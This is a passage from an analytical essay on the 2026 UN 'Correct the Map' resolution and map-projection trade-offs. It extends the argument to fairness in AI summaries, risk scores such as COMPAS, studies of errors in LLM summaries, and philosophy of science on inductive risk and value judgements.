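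On 4 September 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution called "Correct the Map" by 164 votes to 1, with six abstentions. In it, the Assembly encourages governments, schools, international organisations and technology companies to use Equal Earth and other equal-area maps. The resolution is not binding and doesn't ban Mercator's projection.

The resolution's claim about accuracy is limited to area. The central passage, quoted by Dundas, recommends these projections because they "more accurately reproduce the actual areas of the continents", and only where sizes are critical. According to a United Nations news report, the resolution also acknowledges that no projection is perfect and that each suits different purposes.

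The wording about harm is much bolder. According to the same report, the Assembly held that Mercator's distortions have contributed to the "symbolic minimization" of Africa, and described correcting them as "cognitive justice and memorial reparation". Security Risks' *U.N. 'Correct the Map' Resolution May Open New Lawfare Debates* (2026) quotes another passage, according to which the distortion helps minimise "the perceived sizes of Africa, Latin America and South Asia".

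Robert Dussey, Togo's foreign minister, introduced the text. In the United Nations' *General Assembly* transcript, he tells delegates that maps are "never neutral" and, a few minutes later, reassures them that the proposal is about science. The two claims can be consistent, because whether Equal Earth preserves relative areas is a scientific question even though the decision to care about areas on a classroom map is not.

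The United States cast the only vote against. Its delegate objected that the sponsors had presented the text as an "anodyne effort to update cartographic proportions" when it belonged to a larger and "more radical ideological project", and singled out the references to reparations and cognitive justice. The delegate also complained that resolutions like this one distract the United Nations from genuine problems and damage its credibility, but didn't dispute anything about the projections.

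Some who voted in favour had doubts about the same passages. The British delegate supported accurate maps but did not consider old projections "in themselves" to be an injustice that the United Nations should redress. India's delegate said the Assembly was backing equal-area maps in general, not Equal Earth in particular.

The six abstainers were Estonia, Georgia, Lithuania, Moldova, Serbia and Ukraine. Ukraine and Serbia supported the aim of showing continents at their correct relative sizes, but objected to the borders on the political maps that go with Equal Earth. On Patterson's wall map using the new projection, for instance, Crimea was a different colour from the rest of Ukraine. But a projection only determines where each point of the globe goes on the paper, so anyone can use the Equal Earth equations and colour Crimea as part of Ukraine. Delegates spent much of the debate on this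 distinction, and it ended with Russia and Ukraine arguing over who owns Crimea.

### Does Mercator's map do harm?

Campaigners who say Mercator's map harms Africa make three claims: that people who see the map come to believe Africa is smaller than it is, that they therefore think it less important, and that as a result they treat it worse in trade, investment or diplomacy. Dundas reports that Amma Twum-Amoah, an African Union commissioner, argued in March 2026 that the distortion leads people to underestimate the continent's economic, cultural and geopolitical significance.

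Speak Up Africa's *Africa corrects the map* (2026), a statement by one of the groups that started the campaign, claims that the world pictures Africa "at half its true size". Whether that is right depends on what Africa is compared with. Mercator's projection doesn't shrink Africa, and it slightly enlarges the parts away from the equator. Africa looks less than half as big as it should next to Europe, but about right next to Brazil.

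The National objects that the resolution contains no evidence of harm, and that its sponsors moved from a fact about areas to a much bigger claim about thought, economics and politics. The article imagines Australia demanding to be at the centre of world maps on the grounds that its usual spot near the lower right-hand corner creates a bias against it. Other countries would reasonably ask Australia for evidence, and the article argues that African states should have to meet the same standard.

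United Nations University's *A Constructivist Reading of Current Developments in World Politics* defends the broader claim. It argues that nobody designed Mercator's map to marginalise Africa, but that decades of repetition in classrooms and the media made its proportions seem natural, and that this had political effects. This is a plausible account of how a map could cause unintended harm, but the paper includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how large the effect is.

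The link between maps and beliefs about size is the easiest to test. If Mercator's map had shaped people's sense of size, they should overestimate the areas of northern countries roughly as the map does. In 2009 the geographers Sarah Battersby and Daniel Montello asked people to estimate the areas of regions from memory, and found little sign of this pattern. Their result counts against the resolution's claim about perceived sizes, and against the most obvious way the map could do harm. It doesn't rule out harm, since a map might affect how important a continent seems without affecting estimates of its area. Harley, who had more sympathy for Peters than most, had already asked in 1991 for research into how Eurocentric maps influence what people think and do.

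Schools can change their maps without settling whether the Mercator map ever reduced investment in Africa. Relative size is one of the main things pupils might want to learn from a world map, and Mercator's badly distorts it, which is reason enough to use an equal-area map in a lesson about the sizes of countries.

### Accurate in what respect?

The Associated Press reported that, according to advocates and geographers, Equal Earth "shows locations more accurately". The cartographer who wrote the Wisconsin Geospatial News article rightly objected to this phrase. Equal Earth is more accurate about areas and Mercator's map about angles, but neither is better at showing that Nairobi lies just south of the equator. Peters had used the word "accurate" just as loosely when he treated a map with correct areas as correct in general.

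Much of the dispute disappears once people say which criterion they are using to judge a map. Nobody at the United Nations denied that Equal Earth shows areas in their true proportions and Mercator's projection doesn't, and Peters's critics never denied that his map does too. People still disagree about which criterion should decide the choice of map. Comparing areas doesn't help even in choosing between Gall–Peters and Equal Earth, because both show them in exact proportion. Patterson and his colleagues preferred Equal Earth, their own projection, mainly for its shapes and its looks.

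For a sailor in 1569 or a programmer building a street map, the task determined what the map had to preserve. But pupils may use a world map on a classroom wall to compare countries, find them, recognise their outlines or just get a general impression of the world, and these uses favour different maps. Someone has to decide which use matters most, and cartographers have no special authority to decide that.

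## Whether the proof about maps applies to written summaries

Flat maps distort because a sphere is curved and a plane isn't. A paragraph has no curvature, so Gauss's theorem can't show that a summary distorts its sources, and premise 2 needs a separate argument about text. There is such an argument, even simpler than the proof with the rope, but it proves much less.

### Fewer short texts than long ones

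Suppose every text consists only of the 26 letters and the space. There are then 27ⁿ texts of n characters and (27ⁿ − 1)/26 shorter ones, including the empty text, so the texts of n characters outnumber the shorter ones by more than 26 to 1. Anyone who shortens every text of n characters must therefore give several of them the same summary, just as two people in a group of 367 must share a birthday. A reader who has only that summary can't tell which of those texts it came from.

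Real summaries shorten texts by far more than one character. If the originals have 1,000 characters and the summaries have 100, there are about 10¹²⁸⁸ possible originals for every possible summary. Almost all of these originals are gibberish, which weakens the argument a little. Real writing is predictable, so zip programs can halve the size of many documents without losing any text. But a summary has to be readable, unlike a zip file, and there are vastly more sensible collections of a hundred letters to a council than readable summaries of four sentences. So a short summary of a long text does lose information.

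The rope proof shows that every flat map gets distance wrong, but the counting argument shows only that some differences between originals disappear, and the writer can choose which. If two collections of letters differ only in the order they arrived, one summary can fit both, and most readers would never mind that it leaves out the order.

A summary can preserve a chosen property without error if and only if there are at least as many possible summaries as values the property could have. The writer can then use a different summary for each value, and the reader can recover the value from the summary. For instance, a hundred replies that each take one of three positions can split in 5,151 ways. The phrase "70, 25 and 5" identifies one of these in a dozen characters, however long the replies are. Statisticians use a similar idea when they replace data with a sufficient statistic. To estimate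 whether a coin is biased from a hundred independent tosses, they need only the number of heads, because the order of the tosses carries no further information about the coin.

The count of 70, 25 and 5 is exact only after somebody has sorted the replies into three groups. A baker who likes a proposed cycle lane but wants a loading bay outside the shop doesn't fit neatly into any of them, and the sorting may lose what the baker cared about most. Whether that matters depends on what the reader wants to know. A summary that leaves out loading bays is less informative than the replies, but it's false only if the reader takes it to be complete.

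### Outputs that lose nothing relevant

Many AI outputs easily meet the condition. If a user asks for 17 × 23, the answer 391 loses information, strictly speaking, since 1 × 391 gives the same number. But the user wanted only the product, and 391 is exactly right. Converting a bus timetable to the 24-hour clock loses no information, because anyone can convert it back.

Similarly, a verbatim quotation is accurate if it has the same words and names the right speaker, and neither length nor language prevents a model from meeting that standard. Selective quotations can mislead, but when a user asks for the second sentence of a speech, the model doesn't choose what to quote.

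A computer-checked proof is a more impressive case. A model can write a proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. A proof that passes may be ugly or needlessly long, but it is still valid. Distortion can enter when somebody translates the theorem from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, because the formal statement may differ from what the mathematician meant. This is a reason to check the translation carefully, but it doesn't force anyone to give up one desirable property for another.

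Someone defending premise 2 could reply that these outputs still differ from their subjects, since 391 is written in base ten and a quotation lacks the speaker's voice. Every representation differs from its subject in some way, but a difference that nobody has reason to care about can't support a conclusion about values. Premise 2 is therefore false if it is about every AI output. It is much more plausible for summaries of disagreements, where several properties matter at once and space is short.

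### A consultation about a cycle lane

Suppose a council asks residents about a cycle lane and receives 100 replies. Seventy favour the lane, 25 object because it removes parking, and 5 say they would lose disabled access to their homes. The council wants a summary of four sentences of equal length, each about one view. It also sets two criteria: every view must appear, and each view's share of the text must be within ten percentage points of its share of the replies.

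Dividing four sentences in proportion to the replies would give the three views 2.8, 1 and 0.2 sentences, which round to 3, 1 and 0. This meets the criterion about space but leaves out disabled access. If every view gets a sentence, the smallest one takes up at least 25 percent of the text for 5 percent of the replies, which is at least 20 points too much. So no four-sentence summary can meet both criteria, whoever writes it.

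| Length | In favour (70%) | Parking (25%) | Disabled access (5%) | Every view appears | Space within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sentences | 3 (75%) | 1 (25%) | 0 | No | Yes |
| 4 sentences | 2 (50%) | 1 (25%) | 1 (25%) | Yes | No |
| 8 sentences | 5 (62.5%) | 2 (25%) | 1 (12.5%) | Yes | Yes |
| 20 sentences | 14 (70%) | 5 (25%) | 1 (5%) | Yes | Yes |

This closely resembles the conflict between preserving angles and preserving areas on a map, because both criteria are reasonable and skill doesn't help. But the council can meet both criteria by allowing a longer summary, whereas enlarging a map doesn't resolve its conflict. Seven sentences are not enough to meet both criteria, eight are, and twenty match the shares exactly.

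The conflict also depends on measuring space in sentences. A single sentence can report that 70 residents favour the lane, 25 object to losing parking and 5 would lose disabled access. It gives each view roughly equal space, so it fails the council's second criterion, but that criterion was presumably meant to give readers the right idea of the numbers, and the sentence states them. Stating them can also influence readers, however. In the experiment with simulated discussion threads, percentages moved readers towards the majority. One sentence also can't explain why the five residents would lose access or what might be done about it, so a council that wants reasons as well as numbers needs a longer summary.

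### Asking for more

Readers of a chatbot's summary can ask follow-up questions, unlike readers of a printed map. A reader who gets four sentences and asks for four more has eight, so the whole conversation can meet criteria that the first reply can't.

This only partly solves the problem, because the reader has to know what to ask. After reading three sentences in favour of the lane and one about parking, a councillor would have no reason to ask about disabled access. The version that gives every view a sentence makes the question easy to ask, but it also makes five replies look like a quarter of the total. A short closing line saying that five residents raised a separate problem with access would help more than either version.

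Readers also have to make the effort to ask. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Asking a question is different from following a link, and easier, but the figure suggests that many people stop at the first answer. What that answer leaves out therefore matters a good deal.

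### A theorem about risk scores

More text doesn't help with every conflict between criteria. Some American courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that one program, COMPAS, was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, because about the same proportion of Black and white defendants with that rating reoffended.

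Both sides were right about the figures. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the difference ProPublica found follows from the equality Northpointe defended. The relevant quantities are connected by one formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The base rate, p, is the proportion of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the proportion of people rated high risk who reoffend. FPR, the false positive rate, is the proportion of people who don't reoffend who were rated high risk. FNR, the false negative rate, is the proportion of people who reoffend who were rated low risk. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates.

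In the Florida data that ProPublica used, the base rate was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Take an imaginary program that identifies 60 percent of future reoffenders in both groups and whose high-risk ratings are correct 60 percent of the time in both groups:

| For every 1,000 defendants | Base rate 51% | Base rate 39% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
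| Reoffend and have a high-risk rating | 306 (60% of 510) | 234 (60% of 390) |
| All high-risk ratings | 510 | 390 |
| Share of high-risk ratings that are correct | 60% | 60% |
| Don't reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Don't reoffend but have a high-risk rating | 204 (42% of 490) | 156 (26% of 610) |

The false positive rate is 42 percent in one group and 26 percent in the other. Changing the two 60 percent figures doesn't close the gap. As long as both groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR), the first group's false positive rate is about 1.63 times the second's, except in extreme cases, such as when the program's high-risk ratings are never wrong.

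Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for programs that give each person a probability instead of a high or low rating. They started from three conditions. The first, called calibration, is that 60 percent of the people in each group who get a score of 60 percent should reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second is that the people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups. The third is that the people who don't reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

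Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, p. If reoffenders' scores average y and everyone else's average x, then p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). Suppose x and y are the same in both groups but p differs. The equation can hold for two different values of p only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the program predicts perfectly. So an imperfect program can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same base rate.

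Kleinberg and his co-authors also showed that a program can't come close to meeting all three conditions unless its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result also holds for a judge's estimates, and it would hold for a language model that sorted benefit claims by risk of fraud.

This result is the closest counterpart in AI to the theorem about maps. Several desirable properties conflict except in special cases, much as a curved surface can be flattened without distortion only if it is something like a cylinder. But the result is about a whole set of scores. A single defendant's score has no false positive rate, so one can't find the distortion by inspecting that score. The result limits rules for producing outputs, and extending it to each output takes a further argument.

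Chouldechova's theorem could also apply to one stage of writing a summary. Suppose a model first picks out the consultation replies that raise a genuine legal problem and then summarises only those. If 51 percent of replies from one district and 39 percent from another raise such a problem, and the model makes mistakes, then it can't be equally reliable for both districts by all the measures in Chouldechova's formula. This holds however long the summary is. But the theorem needs a correct answer for each reply, and there may be no correct answer about which opinions are important enough to include.

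### Plain errors in AI summaries

Some distortions in a summary are forced on the writer and others are mistakes. To tell them apart, one can compare the summary with others of the same length that the writer could have produced from the same sources. If one of these is better by some criterion and no worse by any other, the original contained a mistake. If every alternative that is better by one criterion is worse by another, the writer faced a forced trade-off. The comparison of Eckert IV with Gall–Peters used the same test.

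Summaries of scientific research offer a good example of plain error. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. (This is Uwe Peters, not the Arno Peters of the world map.) They looked for three ways of broadening a conclusion. A summary could drop a quantity, so that a result about 75 percent of the patients in a trial became a claim about patients in general. It could change the past tense, which describes one sample, to the present. Or it could turn a finding into a recommendation.

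Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o only to summarise the same abstracts, 65 of its summaries did. When they told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The increase over the originals reached 73 percentage points for LLaMA 3.3 70B, while the Claude models ranged from a slight decrease to an increase of 20 points.

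These distortions were avoidable. Changing "is" to "was" adds one letter, so a length limit can't explain why a summary got the tense wrong. Experts' summaries of the same medical articles in NEJM Journal Watch were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts'. Lowering the models' temperature from 0.7 to zero, which makes their word choice less random, cut those odds by 76 percent.

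Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader claims were true, and they accept that general statements can make science easier to understand. Some of the claims may have had good support from other research. But someone who asks for a summary of one trial wants to know what that trial found. The newest models tested date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models, but the distinction they illustrate still applies.

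*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest studies of AI answers about news, also found many avoidable errors. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, worked on it with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists checked 2,709 answers to 30 questions about the news, which the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Thirty-one percent had a serious problem with sources, such as a link to a page that didn't support the claim. Twenty percent had serious inaccuracies, and 14 percent lacked context that a non-expert would need.

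Many of these problems had nothing to do with a lack of space. In late May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April, and Copilot did the same in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Excluding sourcing problems, 18 percent of the answers to "Is Türkiye in the EU?", a question that takes one word to answer, had a significant problem. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quotation, 12 percent had serious problems with it, and some of the quotations appear to be invented.

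Some of the missing context would have taken little space. ChatGPT told a Belgian broadcaster that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source, researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those. That is about 86 percent of the events investigated, whereas ChatGPT's sentence suggests about 11 percent. Replacing 219 with 29 would have made the sentence shorter and more accurate.

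The journalists also found serious cases of assistants adding opinions in 6 percent of the answers that used the broadcasters' material. In one, ChatGPT called the method behind American tariffs "simplistic", a word that the Belgian broadcaster it cited had not used. A length limit can't explain these additions, because it can only force a writer to leave things out.

### Where the trade-offs are real

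Other findings in the EBU study are closer to the cycle lane example. Copilot gave the shortest answers, and 23 percent of them seriously lacked context, compared with about 10 percent for each of the other assistants. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought the short answers were probably the reason. Copilot also had the fewest problems with direct quotations, perhaps because it used so few. But the proportion of Gemini's answers to the BBC's questions that seriously lacked context fell from 36 percent in an earlier round to 5 percent, which would be surprising if brevity were the whole explanation.

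A second trade-off is whether to answer at all, because a model with a given amount of knowledge usually gets more questions wrong when it answers more of them. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU cites a study by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which chatbots' refusal rate fell from 31 percent in August 2024 to zero a year later while false claims became more common. A model could often avoid this choice by stating how uncertain it is, but a BBC journalist complained that Gemini wouldn't give a simple "we don't know".

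The EBU's figures have limitations. Each broadcaster judged answers that were supposed to draw on its own reporting, and public broadcasters have an interest in readers coming to them directly. The share of answers with a serious problem ranged from 26 to 67 percent across broadcasters, which may partly reflect differences in how strict the journalists were. The assistants were also improving. On the BBC's questions, that share fell from 51 to 37 percent in about six months, though the two rounds used slightly different methods and sometimes different versions of the products.

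The EBU (2025) wrote that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) was still citing the original results. A smaller check by the British charity Full Fact suggests that some of the same problems remain. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers asked leading chatbots questions every day for ten weeks and analysed the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many of the answers were accurate, but several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, an error that adding "in England" would usually fix.

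### Minority views

Summaries of public opinion are the hardest case, because a short summary can't give much detail about every unusual view. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions on ten questions and had 18 models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated a summary, partly by how well it represented that opinion. The researchers used these ratings to train an automatic judge that scores how well a summary represents an opinion, from 0 to 1.

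They then collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives, and asked each writer whether most Americans would disagree with them. Every model represented the people who saw themselves as a minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, less than 0.1 separated the best and worst of the 18 models in overall quality. When the researchers instead used software to find opinions with unusual content, most models again represented them less well, by 0.03 to 0.04 on average. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a difference of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size alone doesn't explain the effect.

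Some of the gap may come from the opinions themselves. One person in the self-described minority wasn't sure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data. A vague opinion is hard for any summary to match, and the judge might score the match low even if the model had treated the opinion fairly. The judge's scores also correlated only moderately with people's ratings (a rank correlation of about 0.48).

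Part of the gap is probably a forced trade-off. If the aim is to represent people as well as possible on average, a sentence for the 5 residents with access problems in the cycle lane example is worth including only if it helps each of them more than 14 times as much as another sentence would help each of the 70 supporters. A writer with this aim will often leave the five out, and including them anyway means accepting a lower average.

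But there is evidence that models could do better. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found that summaries became fairer when the prompt made models work with the frequencies of different opinions, especially in larger models. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) adds that smaller models may struggle to extract the frequencies reliably. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), researchers had models write several summaries of a political perspective and kept the one that scored best. The resulting summaries covered more of the perspective and were more faithful to it. If a model can improve on both counts without writing more, its earlier summary contained an error that lack of space doesn't explain.

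More space doesn't settle every disagreement about fairness either. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) tested 13 models on news stories that left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers had all covered. One of their measures rewards a summary for giving each political side equal space, and another for matching the proportions in the sources. The two measures agree when the sources are evenly split. If the sources split 70%, 25% and 5%, as the replies about the cycle lane do, a perfectly proportional summary has a gap of 65 percentage points between the largest and smallest shares, however long it is.

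The 13 models could have handled this trade-off better, however. They tended to over-represent partisan material and under-represent the centre, and medium-sized models often scored better than the largest ones. The Llama 3 models were best at matching the proportions in the sources, while the Gemma 3 models were best at including the people and organisations that the sources mentioned. These results depend on rough labels. The researchers classified each article by its publisher's politics, so a plain report of a vote counts as left-wing if a left-wing newspaper printed it.

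"Equal" coverage can mean equal space for each side or an equal share of each side's points, and a summary can't always provide both. *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) describes showing people pairs of summaries, including summaries of product reviews, and asking which one "equally covers negative and positive opinions". Suppose the reviews of a card reader contain 12 different points of praise and 4 complaints, and a summary has room for 8 points. Four of each would give both sides equal space but include every complaint and only a third of the praise. Six points of praise and two complaints would include half of each side's points but give praise three times as much space. With room for all 16 points, the summary could leave nothing out, and praise would still get three times as much space as complaints.

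## When choosing a distortion is a value judgement

A writer with room for eight of the sixteen points about the card reader has to choose between equal space and equal shares. According to premise 4, that choice is a value judgement. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s over a similar claim, that scientists can't even report their findings without making value judgements.

### How sure is sure enough?

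Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, first set aside three popular arguments for the claim in its title: that having a science at all reflects a judgement that science is worthwhile, that scientists choose which problems to study, and that scientists are human and have preferences. Rudner thought these were too weak, because a critic can reply that the first two decisions come before the research itself, and that a good scientist tries to keep preferences out of it. People often make similar arguments that AI can't be neutral because somebody decided to build the model or because its developers have opinions, and a critic could give the same replies.

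Rudner argues that research itself involves value judgements. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists have to decide how much evidence is enough to accept or reject it, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept on weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

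A little decision theory makes this exact. Suppose a claim has probability p of being true. Let C1 be the cost of asserting it if it is false, and C2 the cost of leaving it out if it is true. Asserting the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × C2. Asserting it is therefore the cheaper option when

p > C1/(C1 + C2)

Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise a patient's old records before prescribing an antibiotic, and a smudged note seems to record an allergy to penicillin. If the model wrongly reports an allergy, the patient gets a slightly worse antibiotic, but if it wrongly leaves the allergy out, the patient could die. If we rate these harms 1 and 9, which if anything understates the difference, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, so the model should report an allergy that has a 30 percent chance of being real. Another smudged note seems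 to mention a conviction for theft. Reporting it falsely would be unjust to the patient, and the doctor doesn't need to know about a real conviction to prescribe. If we rate these harms 9 and 1, the threshold is 0.9, so the model should leave out a conviction that has the same 30 percent chance of being real.

The two notes are equally legible, so only how bad the mistakes are in each case explains the difference. The formula depends only on how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, so nobody has to put a number on the harm of an allergic reaction by itself. But nobody could learn that ratio by studying the records. Using a threshold of 0.5 for everything is also a value judgement, because 0.5 is right only if both mistakes are equally bad.

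Rudner left open whether every scientist consciously makes this judgement, writing that the question "cannot be settled from the armchair". Many researchers accept a one-in-twenty risk of seeing an effect where there is none simply because that is the custom, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that admits there is "nothing sacred" about the usual figures. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) adds that if a scientist settled such a choice by rolling a die, it would be hard to say which values the scientist had adopted.

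People sometimes choose distortions out of habit or without thinking, which is a problem for premise 4. The premise is more plausible as a claim that such choices should rest on value judgements. Someone whose choice could hurt people ought to consider how badly, and a researcher who rolls a die instead is reckless, even if no value judgement went into the choice.

### Doubtful slides

Rudner focused on the moment when a scientist accepts a conclusion. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) showed that similar choices come up much earlier. Inductive risk is the philosopher Carl Hempel's term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas's main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, for two years and then looked for tumours.

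Pathologists later re-examined the same slides of female rats' livers at least twice, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and counted different numbers of tumours. In 1990 seven experts used a new classification meant to be clearer, but still had to resort to majority votes.

A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide healthy will miss some tumours, so regulators may allow too much dioxin. If the pathologist instead calls them all cancerous, the count will include some tumours that aren't there, and regulators may impose needless costs on industry. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count. Hiding each rat's dose is often a good way to keep pathologists from thinking about such consequences, but it couldn't fully work here because the higher doses had left other visible damage in the livers.

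Researchers face the same trade-off between missed effects and false alarms when they choose a statistical test. A larger study can reduce both, but a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats cost about $3 million, according to 1996 figures that Douglas cites.

A language model can correctly report how many tumours the experts found in 1990, but that number depends on how the experts classified doubtful slides. So a summary can reflect a value judgement from its source even if the model's developer didn't make one.

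Douglas also limits the role of values. They can affect how much evidence is enough, but they are never evidence themselves, so "I want X to be true, therefore X is true" is still a bad argument. A developer who dislikes a political party therefore can't use her view to justify having a model play down facts that favour the party. She adds that the consequences of error hardly matter when there is almost no chance of error, and that in some research, such as work on the coherence of atom beams, errors have no obvious consequences for anyone outside the field. There is almost no chance of error when a model multiplies two small numbers, so her argument doesn't apply to the answer.

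### Leaving the decision to others

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) agreed that accepting a hypothesis for practical purposes requires weighing how bad a mistake would be. He concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses, but should report how probable each one is and let other people decide what to do.

In his example, a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for active virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that using a bad batch is 99 times as bad as discarding a good one if the patients are children, but only 9 times as bad if they are monkeys. By the formula, the physician needs a probability above 0.99 that the batch is safe, and the vet needs one above 0.9. If the probability is 0.97, the vet should use the batch and the physician shouldn't.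 The laboratory will give one of them bad advice if it announces only "safe" or "unsafe", but both can make the right decision if it reports 0.97.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of 0.97, he argued, has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. His answer is consistent but hard to put into practice, since the laboratory has to write some number in its report. Jeffrey admitted that the objection was among the weightiest against his view, and that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks print the laws of electromagnetism without probabilities.

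In Douglas's rat liver example, estimates of the danger from dioxin depend on how pathologists classified the ambiguous slides, and a regulator who receives only a probability can't reclassify them.

### Hedging until little doubt remains

Betz proposes that scientists weaken a claim until the evidence puts it beyond reasonable doubt. If they can't defend a single number, they can give a range or, failing that, say that an outcome is possible or that it follows from certain assumptions. In the rat liver case, they could report results for several ways of sorting the slides.

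Betz takes as his model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments. The panel's guidance to its authors distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the highest, authors can give a full probability distribution, and at the lowest they can simply report that scientists understand a process poorly. Betz wants every statement in scientific advice to be as secure as the statement that coal burns, because he thinks experts who build their own moral views into their findings take decisions that belong to elected institutions.

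Hedging works well for the patient's records. "A smudged note may record an allergy to penicillin" is about as certain as anything in the summary, and it lets the doctor decide what to do. Douglas objects that even a statement of uncertainty may be wrong, and that dismissing this possibility as unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz replies that a statement that fully admits ignorance says very little that could be wrong. Any remaining doubt is the kind that applies to every statement, including that the Earth isn't a disc. Decision makers can safely ignore it, so the regress that worried Jeffrey ends in practice.

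But someone still has to decide how far to hedge. A weaker claim is less likely to be false but also less likely to be useful, and "beyond reasonable doubt" is a threshold too. Criminal courts set theirs high largely because convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele (2012) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by generalising his assumption about the form their reports must take. For instance, an adviser who may write only "likely" or "very likely" must decide which mistake would be worse when a result is borderline.

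### True claims that don't all fit

Jeffrey and Betz were writing mainly about whether to assert a finding, but summarizing also requires choosing which claims to include. The threshold formula doesn't help with that choice. If a claim is certain, p is 1 and the expected harm of asserting it is zero, so every certain claim passes if omitting it would do any harm. A summary that included them all could be nearly as long as its sources.

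Hedging can even make selection harder, because hedges take up space. A 100-word overview has room for ten 10-word claims, but only six if each claim also needs a five-word hedge. Even if every claim in the two fluoride overviews had come with a perfectly accurate probability, the overviews would probably still have left readers with different opinions.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher has used maps to explain why truth alone can't settle what to include. Kitcher and Varzi (2000) argue in *Some Pictures Are Worth 2ℵ0 Sentences* that even a bare outline of Manhattan with a pointer to the north is worth infinitely many true sentences. Counting the truths in two maps therefore isn't enough to show which is better.

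In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher found no good reason to believe there could be an ideal atlas that serves every purpose. *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (Brown 2010) illustrates this with three kinds of map. Hikers need a topographic map that shows hills, but hills would clutter an electoral map, and a subway map can leave out both hills and voting districts.

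Kitcher thinks that science is similar. There are infinitely many truths about the arrangement of things in an office, to use Brown's example, and almost nobody wants to know them. Scientists look for significant truths, and which truths are significant depends on a group's interests and history. Kitcher thinks science has no goal, such as explaining events by their fundamental causes, that would make the same truths significant for everyone, because a good explanation depends on the question. For instance, a physical and chemical account of every birth would be a poor explanation of a trend in the numbers of boys and girls, which natural selection might explain well.

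On this account, all significance comes from practical goals and natural curiosity. Brown objects that curiosity is a weak foundation, because people may not agree on what is interesting. That seems right, and it suggests that curiosity can't supply a neutral ranking of the points in a summary. But it doesn't make selection arbitrary, because once somebody has a definite interest, it is often a matter of fact which truths bear on it.

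### Maps that look neutral

In *Maps and the Epistemic Risks of Visual Representation* (2024), Kukla argues that no map is value neutral. Kukla focuses on what Stephanie Harvard and Eric Winsberg call representational risk, the risk that a representation will mislead people even though it is accurate by its own conventions. This differs from the risk of accepting something false, which concerned Rudner and Douglas. According to Kukla, mapmakers face at least three kinds of representational risk and can't avoid any of them.

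Aesthetic risk comes from a map's colours, lines and symbols. Kukla prints two maps of murder sites with identical information, but one makes the sites much easier to see. That map is better designed for a reader who wants to find murder sites, but making one pattern stand out draws attention away from others. The order and wording of a summary can do the same.

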